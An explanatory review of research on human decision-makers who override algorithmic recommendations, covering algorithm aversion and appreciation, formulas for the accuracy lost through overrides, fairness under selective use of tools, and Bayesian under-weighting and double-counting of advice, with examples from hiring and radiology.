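# When Human Decision-Makers Do Not Follow Algorithmic Recommendations: Measuring, Explaining and Reducing the Loss of Accuracy and Fairness

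## What it means to depart from an algorithm's recommendation

An algorithmic recommendation is a prediction or proposed action that software produces for a decision-maker, the person who sees the recommendation and has the final say. Recruiters, judges, doctors and loan officers all work with such recommendations but do not always follow them. For example, a recruiter may decline to hire a candidate whom a screening tool with a good record has labelled a "top performer". A decision that goes against the recommendation in a particular case is called an override.

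Overrides matter because developers usually measure the accuracy and fairness of the algorithm alone, while job candidates are affected by the recruiter's decision. Suppose a tool rates women and men alike, but the recruiter turns down half of the women it rates highly and only a tenth of the men. The hiring is then unfair even though the tool treats both groups equally. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US computing-research body, notes that unless the decision-maker strictly follows the recommendation, the fairness of the output need not carry over to the decisions. Conversely, an algorithm that fails some fairness measure may still leave the final decisions fairer than people would make them alone. The people affected therefore have most reason to care about system-level accuracy and fairness,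 meaning the accuracy and fairness of the final decisions.

### Advising and deciding

Some algorithms make decisions themselves, such as an email filter that moves messages to the spam folder without anyone reviewing the choice. An advisory algorithm supplies one input among several, and a person is free to disregard it. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) notes that the clinician remains the final decision-maker in most medical deployments, and concludes that the practical question is how a system's design affects clinicians' reliance on it, more than how accurate the algorithm is.

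The law is one reason to leave the final decision to a person. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, a summary from an association of privacy professionals, lists the exceptions, which include explicit consent and contractual necessity. Even under an exception, the person affected can demand human intervention. Institutions also need someone to answer for wrong decisions, hear appeals, and consider facts that the algorithm's designers did not think to include.

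Whether an algorithm advises or decides depends partly on how often people depart from its recommendations, even when a person formally makes the final decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores for the probability of repayment. The lender made the final decision about each loan, so the score was formally only advice. The court nevertheless held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score. The judges relied on the referring court's account of the facts, in which a poor score led almost automatically to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

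### Consulting a tool and following it

A professional may also never consult a tool. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes between an organisation's choice to buy a tool, a professional's choice to consult it regularly ("adoption"), and the rate at which the professional replaces an initial judgement with the tool's output ("reliance"). Research on overrides often uses "adoption" instead to mean acting on the algorithm's output, so that full adoption means following it in every case. That meaning is better for measuring lost accuracy, because a recruiter who reads every score but ignores them all gains nothing from the tool.

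The study is based on interviews with 16 people in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector. Four things shaped whether professionals consulted a tool: their own background, their view of the tool, the consequences for themselves, and the effects they expected on others. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff used software that searches large collections of documents, but clinicians seldom did, even though reviewing patient histories takes up much of their working time. Two interviewees described reasons for avoiding a tool that have nothing to do with its accuracy. One said that clinicians who pay for expensive malpractice insurance do not want direction from a tool that leaves them liable. The other described judges who fear that a mistake made with an AI tool could hurt them in a later election campaign. The sample is small, with only two interviewees from law, so it is better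 evidence that such reasons exist than of how common they are.

Evaluations of a tool need to measure how often people consult it separately from how often they follow it. Suppose doctors at a hospital follow a tool's recommendation in 40% of cases. They may open the tool every time and reject its recommendation in the other 60%, or they may open it in only 40% of cases and always comply. Better explanations of the recommendations might help if the doctors are rejecting them, but would do little if the doctors aren't opening the tool, where the obstacle is more likely to be a clumsy login or a worry about lawsuits.

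### Beliefs, tastes and private information

The recruiter who turned down the "top performer" did consult the tool, and could have departed from it for different reasons. The label may not have changed the recruiter's mind enough. A prior belief is the probability that a person assigns before seeing the algorithm's output, and a posterior belief is the probability they assign afterwards. A recruiter who gives a candidate a 40% chance of being a top performer, and raises it to 70% after reading the label, has a prior of 0.4 and a posterior of 0.7. If hiring is worthwhile whenever the chance is above one half, a recruiter who moves only from 40% to 45% will decline. That decision is sensible given the recruiter's belief, so any mistake lies in the belief.

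Beliefs can also differ by group. Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that comes from beliefs, correct or mistaken, about average differences between groups. For example, a recruiter who thinks men are better at mathematics may give a woman an initial chance of 35% and an otherwise identical man 45%, so that the same label raises only the man's chance above 50%. Taste-based discrimination comes from liking or disliking a group, regardless of beliefs about its performance. A recruiter might put a woman's chance at 80% and still reject her because he prefers to work with men.

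CCC explains why the distinction matters for policy. A decision-maker who discriminates statistically uses group membership in place of missing information about the individual, so better information about the individual, such as an accurate prediction, should in principle reduce the unequal treatment. The same prediction gives a decision-maker who dislikes the group no reason to change. The workshop report describes a decision-maker whose beliefs about the groups are correct, and notes that US law allows some forms of statistical discrimination if the decision-maker can prove that decisions without the group information would be statistically worse. A recruiter with mistaken beliefs about the groups uses group membership in the same way, but also makes less accurate decisions.

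Finally, the recruiter may have private information, which is any relevant fact available to the decision-maker but not to the algorithm. Overriding the recommendation because of such information improves the decision, as when a former employer reveals by phone that the candidate invented a qualification.

All of these cases look the same in the firm's records, which show a favourable label and no job offer. A hiring experiment can separate beliefs from tastes by asking participants for probability estimates before they hire anyone, but few employers ask their recruiters to record such estimates.

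### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts. A meta-analysis of 136 studies in 2000 found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10%. Experts still resisted them, and for decades researchers relied mostly on anecdotes to explain why.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested one explanation in five experiments with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done relative to their classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data that participants saw. Some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Those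 who saw or made forecasts learned the student's true standing after each one. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. Humans made 15–29% more error in forecasts about the MBA students, and 90–97% more when ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. This held even among those who had seen the model outperform the human, although the difference was not statistically reliable in one of the four experiments that allow this comparison. Seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence in it in all four, whereas seeing a human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues used the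 term "algorithm aversion" for this tendency to choose a human forecaster over a superior algorithm.

Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite. They gave participants identical advice and changed only the description of its source. In one experiment 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true figure was 164), and could revise their guess. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% of the way when they thought other people had. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the romantic attraction result, and on average they expected aversion to the algorithm.

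The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues studied people who had not yet seen the algorithm perform, and they point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who lacked that experience also preferred the model or were indifferent. Preferences also depend on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. In another of the 2019 experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Seventy US national security professionals were less receptive still. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and they forecast less accurately than members of the public who had received the same algorithmic advice.

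Later syntheses found that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and favoured humans by 0.50 elsewhere. Two people can therefore disagree about the same tool. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a recruiter may see ranking CVs as an impersonal chore that software does well, while the applicants see it as very personal. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They add that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

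### Following advice as much as one should

Aversion and appreciation compare an algorithm with some other source of judgement, so they do not show whether a person follows advice as much as they should. Judging the recruiter's decision requires comparing it with the payoff-maximising benchmark, which is the set of decisions that would score highest on the stated objective, given the algorithm's output and everything else the decision-maker knows. The adoption gap is the difference between how far a decision-maker follows the algorithm and how far they would follow it under that benchmark.

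A further experiment by Logg and colleagues, with 671 participants, shows how far the two comparisons can diverge. In a visual estimation task, some participants received an estimate from one randomly chosen person, and others received one from an algorithm that had averaged the estimates of 314 people. For the best accuracy, participants should go halfway towards a single stranger's guess, since neither guess deserves more trust. They should go all the way towards the average of 314 guesses, because their own guess adds almost nothing to it. Participants went 24% of the way towards the stranger and 34% of the way towards the algorithm. They appreciated the algorithm, but fell much further short of the benchmark with it, by 66 percentage points against 26. Conversely, a recruiter who ignores a tool can appear averse to algorithms but has no adoption gap if the tool is poor, or if the recruiter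 has just had that phone call from the former employer.

The two labels also suggest a choice between accepting and rejecting, which fits a yes-or-no hiring decision better than a forecast or a budget. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed them an AI-generated portfolio and let them revise. 81% made changes, and 95% of those who did moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance. Moving only halfway was not necessarily a mistake, because participants received either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio at random, and which one they received changed how much risk they took without detectably changing their return per unit of risk. Measuring how far people move towards advice can show whether they lost anything only if there is also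 a benchmark to compare their decisions with.

People can match the benchmark on average and still make errors in individual cases. In an experiment on demand forecasts for 20 products, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that people tend to mix their own prediction with the algorithm's in a fixed proportion, whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. As a result, they follow the algorithm too closely when their private information is valuable and not closely enough when it is not. This raised prediction error by 20–61%.

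"Aversion" may also be the wrong name for the cause. In work on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own judgement than to a lack of confidence in the AI. This is consistent with the drop from 88% to 66% when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate. If they are right, building trust in the tool would address the smaller part of the problem.

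### Two claims about overrides

One claim about advisory tools, including the recruiter's, is that even a good one can achieve little when its users have biased beliefs or tastes. If recruiters have a mistaken view of women's ability and give the prediction too little weight, the mistake will still affect the hiring decision. If they dislike hiring women, even a perfect prediction will not change their decision. In both cases, improving the algorithm's accuracy or fairness may make little difference to applicants.

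Several people whom Yu and Talwalkar interviewed took the rival view that overrides add knowledge the tool lacks. One, from law, said that a lawyer who has read a whole case file will sometimes pull out a document the software had classified as irrelevant. On this view, a firm that forced its staff to follow every recommendation would lose information it already pays for.

Both claims can be true of the same office, or even of the same recruiter on different days. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's existing knowledge and the distortion from how the person uses the recommendation. An informative tool can therefore still make decisions worse if the distortion is larger than the added value.

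The claims imply different things about the candidates the recruiter rejects. If the overrides rest on private information, the rejected "top performers" would have done worse in the job than the hired candidates with the same label. If the overrides rest on tastes or mistaken beliefs, the rejected candidates would have done about as well, and members of one group would probably be over-represented among them. However, no one can observe how a rejected candidate would have performed.

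## Calculating what is lost when recommendations are overridden

Unlike employers, researchers can build experiments around cases whose answers they already know. They can then calculate the loss from overrides with simple arithmetic, and an employer can see from that calculation what it would have to estimate.

### Setting the benchmark

Suppose a tool recommends hiring or rejecting each of 100 candidates, and 80 of its recommendations are right. The recruiter phones former employers and, in ten cases, hears something that counts against the recommendation. The tool is wrong in nine of those ten. The best use of both sources is to override the ten and follow the other 90, which gives 88 correct decisions. If all mistakes are equally serious, 88 is the payoff-maximising benchmark. A recruiter who always followed the tool would get 80 right, eight fewer than the benchmark.

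Full adoption is therefore right only when the decision-maker has no useful information that the tool lacks and shares its objective. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) model a hiring manager who may meet neither condition. The manager has private information from conversations with applicants and may prefer people who are pleasant to work with over people who are good at the job.

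When someone overrides a recommendation to pursue a different objective, whether that counts as a loss depends on whose objective the benchmark uses. Hiring a less able friend is a loss by the company's objective. But the tool may be designed to predict the wrong outcome, such as first-year sales when the company cares more about how long people stay. Overrides that correct for this are a gain.

The benchmark can never be lower than what the person or the tool achieves alone, since the person could always ignore the tool or always follow it. Amin and colleagues make the related point that an informative recommendation cannot worsen the decisions of someone who shares the objective and updates their beliefs correctly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the better of the two solo results as a baseline. The gap between that baseline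 and the benchmark is the most that combining person and tool can add. For the recruiter, the gap is eight percentage points, assuming the recruiter alone would get no more than 80 right. When the gap is close to zero, letting people override the tool cannot do much good.

### The override formula

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong decision. Let A be the tool's accuracy, r the share of cases in which the person overrides it, and q the share of those overrides that are correct. Correct overrides add rq to accuracy and mistaken ones subtract r(1 − q), so:

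system accuracy = A + rq − r(1 − q) = A + r(2q − 1)

In 2025 Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues set out the identities behind this formula and worked through what follows from them.

Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and a recruiter who cannot spot its errors overrides 20% of its recommendations. One recommendation in five is wrong, so one override in five corrects an error, and q is 20%. System accuracy is then 80% + 20% × (40% − 100%), or 68%. Out of 100 candidates, the recruiter corrects four of the tool's errors and adds 16 new ones.

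Overrides raise accuracy only if q exceeds 50%, which is hard to achieve when the tool is good. A recruiter whose overrides are right 40% of the time finds errors twice as often as chance, yet still lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%. Random overrides also reduce accuracy more when the tool is better. If the tool is right 95% of the time, overriding 20% of its recommendations at random would lower accuracy to 77%, a loss of 18 points, compared with 12 for the tool that is right 80% of the time.

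People who override very often cannot be right in 50% of their overrides, because the tool does not make enough errors. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who overrides more than 20% of the recommendations from a tool that is 90% accurate will do worse than the tool, even if they correct every error.

The formula can also be solved for q if the tool's accuracy, the final accuracy and the override rate are known. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan in which the tool was right about 67% of the time. One group of participants overrode 14% of its recommendations and reached an accuracy of 61.5%. Only about 29% of their overrides were correct, slightly below the 33% expected from overriding at random. In another experiment, the tool was right only 57% of the time and participants overrode 40% of its recommendations. About 53% of those overrides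 were correct, which raised accuracy by a little over two percentage points.

A gain that small can easily be luck. If a tool is right in seven out of ten cases and someone overrides three recommendations at random, they have an 18% chance of beating the tool. A larger sample does not always solve this. If the tool is right in 60 out of 100 cases and someone overrides five recommendations at random, the chance is 31%. A trial therefore needs many overrides, not only many cases, to estimate q reliably.

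With more than two options the formula needs another term, because a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose wrongly.

### What the rate of agreement hides

An employer can easily calculate how often its recruiters agree with a tool, but a low rate does not by itself show a loss. Here is what can happen with an 80% accurate tool when recruiters agree with it in 80% of cases:

| Share of overrides that are correct | Final accuracy |
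|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% (random overrides) | 68% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. When a tool is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. In the paper's pilot study, 121 online participants decided on 12 loan applications, four of which came with a wrong recommendation. Participants who also saw the financial outcome that the software predicted for each choice tended to follow the recommendations more often, especially the wrong ones. This would have counted as an improvement in an evaluation based on agreement.

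Agreement can also be high when the tool has no influence. Suppose a recruiter's own judgement matches the recommendation in 80 of 100 cases, and the recruiter keeps to that judgement in the other 20. The rate of agreement is 80%, but the tool has not changed any decisions. For this reason, Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person takes the tool's recommendation when it differs from their own judgement.

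Measuring reliance in this way requires a record of what people thought before they saw the recommendation. Researchers can also use that record to calculate two rates described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). One is how often people who start out wrong switch to a correct recommendation, and the other is how often people who start out right resist an incorrect one. Someone who follows every recommendation scores 100% on switching and zero on resisting.

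These rates judge each decision by how it turned out, which rewards luck. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), propose judging it by whether the person should have expected the tool to do better. They imagine a task on which the person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. Someone who overrides that AI without any special information, and happens to be right, has still made a poor choice. Conversely, a recruiter who rejects a recommended candidate after a damning reference may have acted sensibly even if the reference later proves false.

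### Following too often and following the wrong advice

Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, also uses this definition. Guo and colleagues object that such definitions don't separate the problem of following a tool too often or too rarely overall from the problem of following it in the wrong cases.

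Guo and colleagues separate the two by calculating the best result someone could get by following the tool exactly as often as the real person does, but choosing when to follow it as well as the information allows. The drop from the benchmark to this result is the "reliance loss". The further drop to the person's actual result is the "discrimination loss", where discrimination means telling good advice from bad, not unequal treatment of groups.

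The recruiter who overrides 20 recommendations at random gets 68 decisions right, 20 fewer than the benchmark of 88. A recruiter who had to override 20 but chose them well would start with the ten cases in which the phone calls raised doubts. The other ten overrides would mostly be mistakes, leaving about 80 correct decisions. Roughly eight of the 20 extra errors therefore come from overriding too often, and 12 from overriding the wrong recommendations.

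This split changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people follow the AI too often. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall from the benchmark came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, which lowering people's general trust in the AI would have done little to fix.

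In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews with help from a tool that was much better at the task than they were. The benchmark was barely higher than the result of following the tool every time, so participants had almost no chance of beating the tool. Failing to do so in such an experiment is weak evidence about how well people use advice.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. An analyst who looks up the right answer to each review credits the ideal decision-maker with knowledge that nobody could have had. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a more conservative benchmark that groups similar cases together, and it supported the same conclusions.

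Another difficulty is that participants may have little to gain from being accurate. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described how they paid participants, 47 mentioned a bonus on top of base pay, and most of the others mentioned only base pay. Someone on a flat fee who accepts every recommendation to finish sooner may be maximising their own payoff while falling short of the researchers' benchmark.

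### When one kind of error costs more

The override formula counts all errors equally, but a company may lose more from a bad hire than from missing a good worker. McLaughlin and Spiess give each error its own cost. When a recruiter rejects a recommended candidate, a correct override saves the cost of a bad hire, and a mistaken one incurs the cost of a missed good worker. Such overrides pay off on average if:

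q > cost of a missed good worker ÷ (cost of a missed good worker + cost of a bad hire)

With equal costs the threshold is 50%, as before. If a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good worker, the threshold for rejecting a recommended candidate falls to 25%. Suppose a recruiter rejects 20 recommended candidates and is right about eight. Accuracy falls, because 12 mistakes outnumber eight corrections. But if a bad hire costs $30,000 and a missed good worker $10,000, the company avoids $240,000 in losses and gives up $120,000. The threshold for hiring someone the tool rejected rises to 75%.

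Such a gain may also mean that the tool's developers chose the wrong cut-off. At these costs, the tool should recommend only candidates with at least a 75% chance of doing well. Changing the cut-off might then achieve much of what the recruiter's overrides do.

### How a fair tool can lead to unequal hiring

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a tool recommends 50 of each. Managers hire only recommended candidates, but they reject 10% of the recommended men and 30% of the recommended women, so they hire 45 men and 35 women. The selection rates differ by ten percentage points, although the tool recommended men and women at the same rate.

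Overrides can also make accuracy differ between groups. Suppose 80% of the recommendations are right for both men and women, and managers are no better than chance at spotting the errors. They override the recommendations for 5% of men and 15% of women. By the override formula, accuracy falls to 77% for men and 71% for women.

The gap in selection rates alone does not show that the managers were biased, since they may have had good reasons for the extra rejections. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) uses a measure that takes merit into account, "equality of opportunity", which requires that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of selection.

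A tool that meets this standard can still make decisions less fair than they would be without it. Suppose managers working alone select 50% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, and a new tool recommends 60% of the qualified people in each group. If the managers follow the tool only for men, they will select 60% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, which doubles the gap. If the tool had recommended 45% of each group, following it for only one group could not have widened the gap, because 45% lies between the managers' own two rates.

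Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A tool that is safe however people use it must have no larger gap than people had on their own. It must also treat the disadvantaged group at least as favourably as people did, and the advantaged group no more favourably, for every type of candidate. If people already treat the groups equally, only a tool that copies their decisions meets these conditions.

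These conditions can conflict with accuracy. In the example, a tool that finds 60% of qualified people is more useful to the company than one that finds 45%, but managers can use it, unlike the other, to produce unequal outcomes. Ge and colleagues show that sometimes no tool can be fair by itself, safe under selective use and more accurate than people. They conclude that designers who care about final decisions may do better to drop the requirement that the tool be fair by itself.

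### How often assisted people beat both

Experiments can test directly whether people using a tool do better than both the tool alone and people without it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues in which this happened in 16 of 53 cases. They describe the 53 cases as articles, but Hemmer and colleagues counted experiments, and all 16 successes came from two articles. Success was therefore rarer across research teams than 16 in 53.

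*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. However, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 in tasks where they chose between fixed options. The person made the final decision in almost all the experiments.

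The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where the AI alone was better than people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. Overrides therefore corrected 17 more errors than they introduced per 100 photographs, but introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own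 judgement, which means a higher q in the formula.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The gap was 0.20 once the researchers removed outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 results are still more relevant to tools such as risk scores.

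The shortfall probably arises partly because people struggle to recognise bad advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 low-confidence questions, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly. Showing participants the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy on those 46 questions but did not meaningfully improve it on the other 76.

Whether the shortfall matters in practice depends on the alternatives. Where the law requires a person to decide, the tool cannot decide alone, so the improvement over unassisted people is the more useful figure. The experiments may also misjudge the effect of overrides in a real office. Unlike an online worker reading hotel reviews, a hiring manager can phone an applicant's former employer, and this extra information could make overrides more accurate. But a manager may also have friends among the applicants,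 and favoring them could make overrides less accurate and less fair.

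## Testing whether decision-makers give the advice enough weight

The override formula measures how much accuracy people lose by departing from a tool's advice, but it does not explain why they depart. They may depart because the advice changes their minds too little. Researchers can test this by asking people for a probability before and after they see the advice, then comparing how much it changed with how much the advice justified changing it.

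### How far a belief should move

The comparison is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance means odds of 1:4, and a 50% chance means odds of 1:1. Suppose a tool gives the label "top" to 72% of the people who turn out to be top performers and to 8% of everyone else. The label is then nine times as common among top performers, and statisticians call this figure its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, multiplies the odds by it:

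posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two candidates receive the label. Before seeing it, the recruiter gave the man a 40% chance of being a top performer and the woman a 20% chance. The recruiter should multiply each candidate's odds by 9 but multiplies them by only 3. The recruiter then hires anyone whose updated chance is above 50%.

| Candidate | Prior | Odds × 3 | Decision | Odds × 9 | Decision |
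|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 40% | 67% | Hire | 86% | Hire |
| Woman | 20% | 43% | Reject | 69% | Hire |

Researchers measure the shortfall with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The label should add log 9 to the recruiter's log-odds but adds only log 3, which is half as much, so the recruiter gives the label a weight of 0.5 for both candidates. If researchers compared percentage points instead, they would wrongly conclude that the recruiter took the label more seriously for the man, whose chance rose by 27 points, than for the woman, whose chance rose by 23. Psychologists call changing a belief by less than the evidence warrants conservatism.

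People may also misjudge the weight of what they already believed. Economists therefore often use a formula that David Grether proposed in 1980, with one weight for each source:

posterior log-odds = b × log of the likelihood ratio + d × prior log-odds

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1, while the recruiter has b = 0.5 and d = 1. One candidate is not enough to estimate both weights, because the man's rise from 40% to 67% would also fit a recruiter who ignored the prior (d = 0) and gave the label a weight of 0.32. That recruiter would have put the woman at 67% too, so comparing candidates with different priors separates the two weights.

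### When a small change in belief changes the decision

The recruiter underestimates the man's chances by 19 percentage points but hires him anyway, so the error does no harm. The woman is not offered a job that she should have been offered. With a threshold of 50%, a recruiter who multiplies the odds by 9 hires every labelled candidate with a prior above 10%, while one who multiplies by 3 hires only those with a prior above 25%. Conservatism therefore does harm only when the prior is between 10% and 25%. The harm is greatest near the top of that range, where full updating would give a candidate almost a 75% chance of success. Near the bottom, hiring and rejecting are about equally good choices.

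Who loses out depends on the threshold. If a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good worker, the threshold is 75%, and the candidates who lose out are those with priors between 25% and 50%. The woman misses this threshold even with full updating, which takes her to 69%. Full updating would take the man to 86% and get him the job, but he is rejected because the recruiter gives the tool too little weight and puts him at 67%. To estimate the loss, an employer therefore needs to know both how much weight its recruiters give the tool and how many candidates fall in the affected range.

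Conservatism can also widen the gap between groups even when the tool is group-blind and recruiters underweight it equally for everyone. This happens if more women than men have priors in the critical range. Full updating would reduce this damage but would not correct a mistaken prior. If the woman's chance before the label was really 40%, it should be 86% afterwards, but a recruiter who starts from 20% and updates fully reaches only 69%.

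### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the label has been new evidence, but a tool often relies on facts that the recruiter has already considered. Suppose the recruiter starts with odds of 1:4 that a candidate will be a top performer, then reads an aptitude test result that is four times as common among top performers as among other candidates. The odds become 1:1, or 50%. The tool then recommends the candidate based only on that test. The recommendation adds no information, so the chance should stay at 50%. A recruiter who multiplies by four again reaches odds of 4:1, or 80%. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is treating the algorithm's output as independent of one's own information when both rest partly on the same evidence.

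Double-counting and conservatism can partly cancel out. A recruiter who treats the recommendation as new evidence but gives it only half weight multiplies the odds by two instead of four and ends at 67%, which is closer to the correct 50% than the 80% that full weight would produce. Persuading this recruiter to trust the tool more would therefore make the belief less accurate. A researcher who looked only at the tool's track record would expect the odds to quadruple and would wrongly conclude that the recruiter had moved too little, although the odds should not have changed at all.

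Whether evidence is shared or separate can make a very large difference. In a medical example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. Flags from both raise it to 83% if they used separate evidence, but it stays at 6.5% if both flags came from the same laboratory result.

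### How overlap can make assistance harmful

Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when double-counting outweighs the benefit of advice. They start from their split between added information and distortion, which is an exact identity for squared error and some similar measures of loss:

gain from assistance = value of the advice's added information − behavioural penalty

The first term is how much the advice would reduce a perfect updater's expected error, given what they already know. The penalty is the average distance between the perfect updater's decisions and the person's actual ones, measured by the same loss.

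The model then represents all knowledge as a pool of small, equally informative clues. The person and the AI each have some of these clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. The person knows how accurate their own information and the AI's are, but ignores the correlation between the two. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI improves the person's decisions, because most of its clues are new to the person. If the overlap is above one half, a weak AI makes the decisions worse.

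The table applies the model's formulas to three levels of overlap, assuming the person's clues are as informative as the background knowledge everyone starts with. The AI's strength is its precision (one divided by the variance of its error) relative to the person's, so at a strength of 1 the two are equally precise.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
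| Low (45%) | Never | Strength below 1.55 | Strength above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | Strength below 0.68 | Strength from 0.68 to 1.10 | Strength above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | Strength below 1 | Never | Strength above 1 |

In this case the high-overlap regime begins at 75%. From that level up, either the person or the AI, whichever is better, should decide alone. Correlation neglect causes all of the harm from working together, which a perfect updater would avoid. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone will eventually be best at every level of overlap.

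That conclusion depends on people making only this mistake. A conservative person would give the shared clues less than full weight, which could reduce the penalty. Amin and colleagues also leave measuring the overlap in real occupations to future work. The overlap is probably low for a recruiter who phones former employers, and higher for a radiologist who examines the same X-ray as the AI.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

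In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists for both mistakes. They asked the radiologists to examine chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. The experiment varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

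Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once, which is enough to measure the average effect of the AI. The log-odds test needs the same person's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI, which two smaller groups provided. In one group, 33 radiologists read every case under all four combinations of information, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier readings. In the other, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

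The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved the radiologists' accuracy, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

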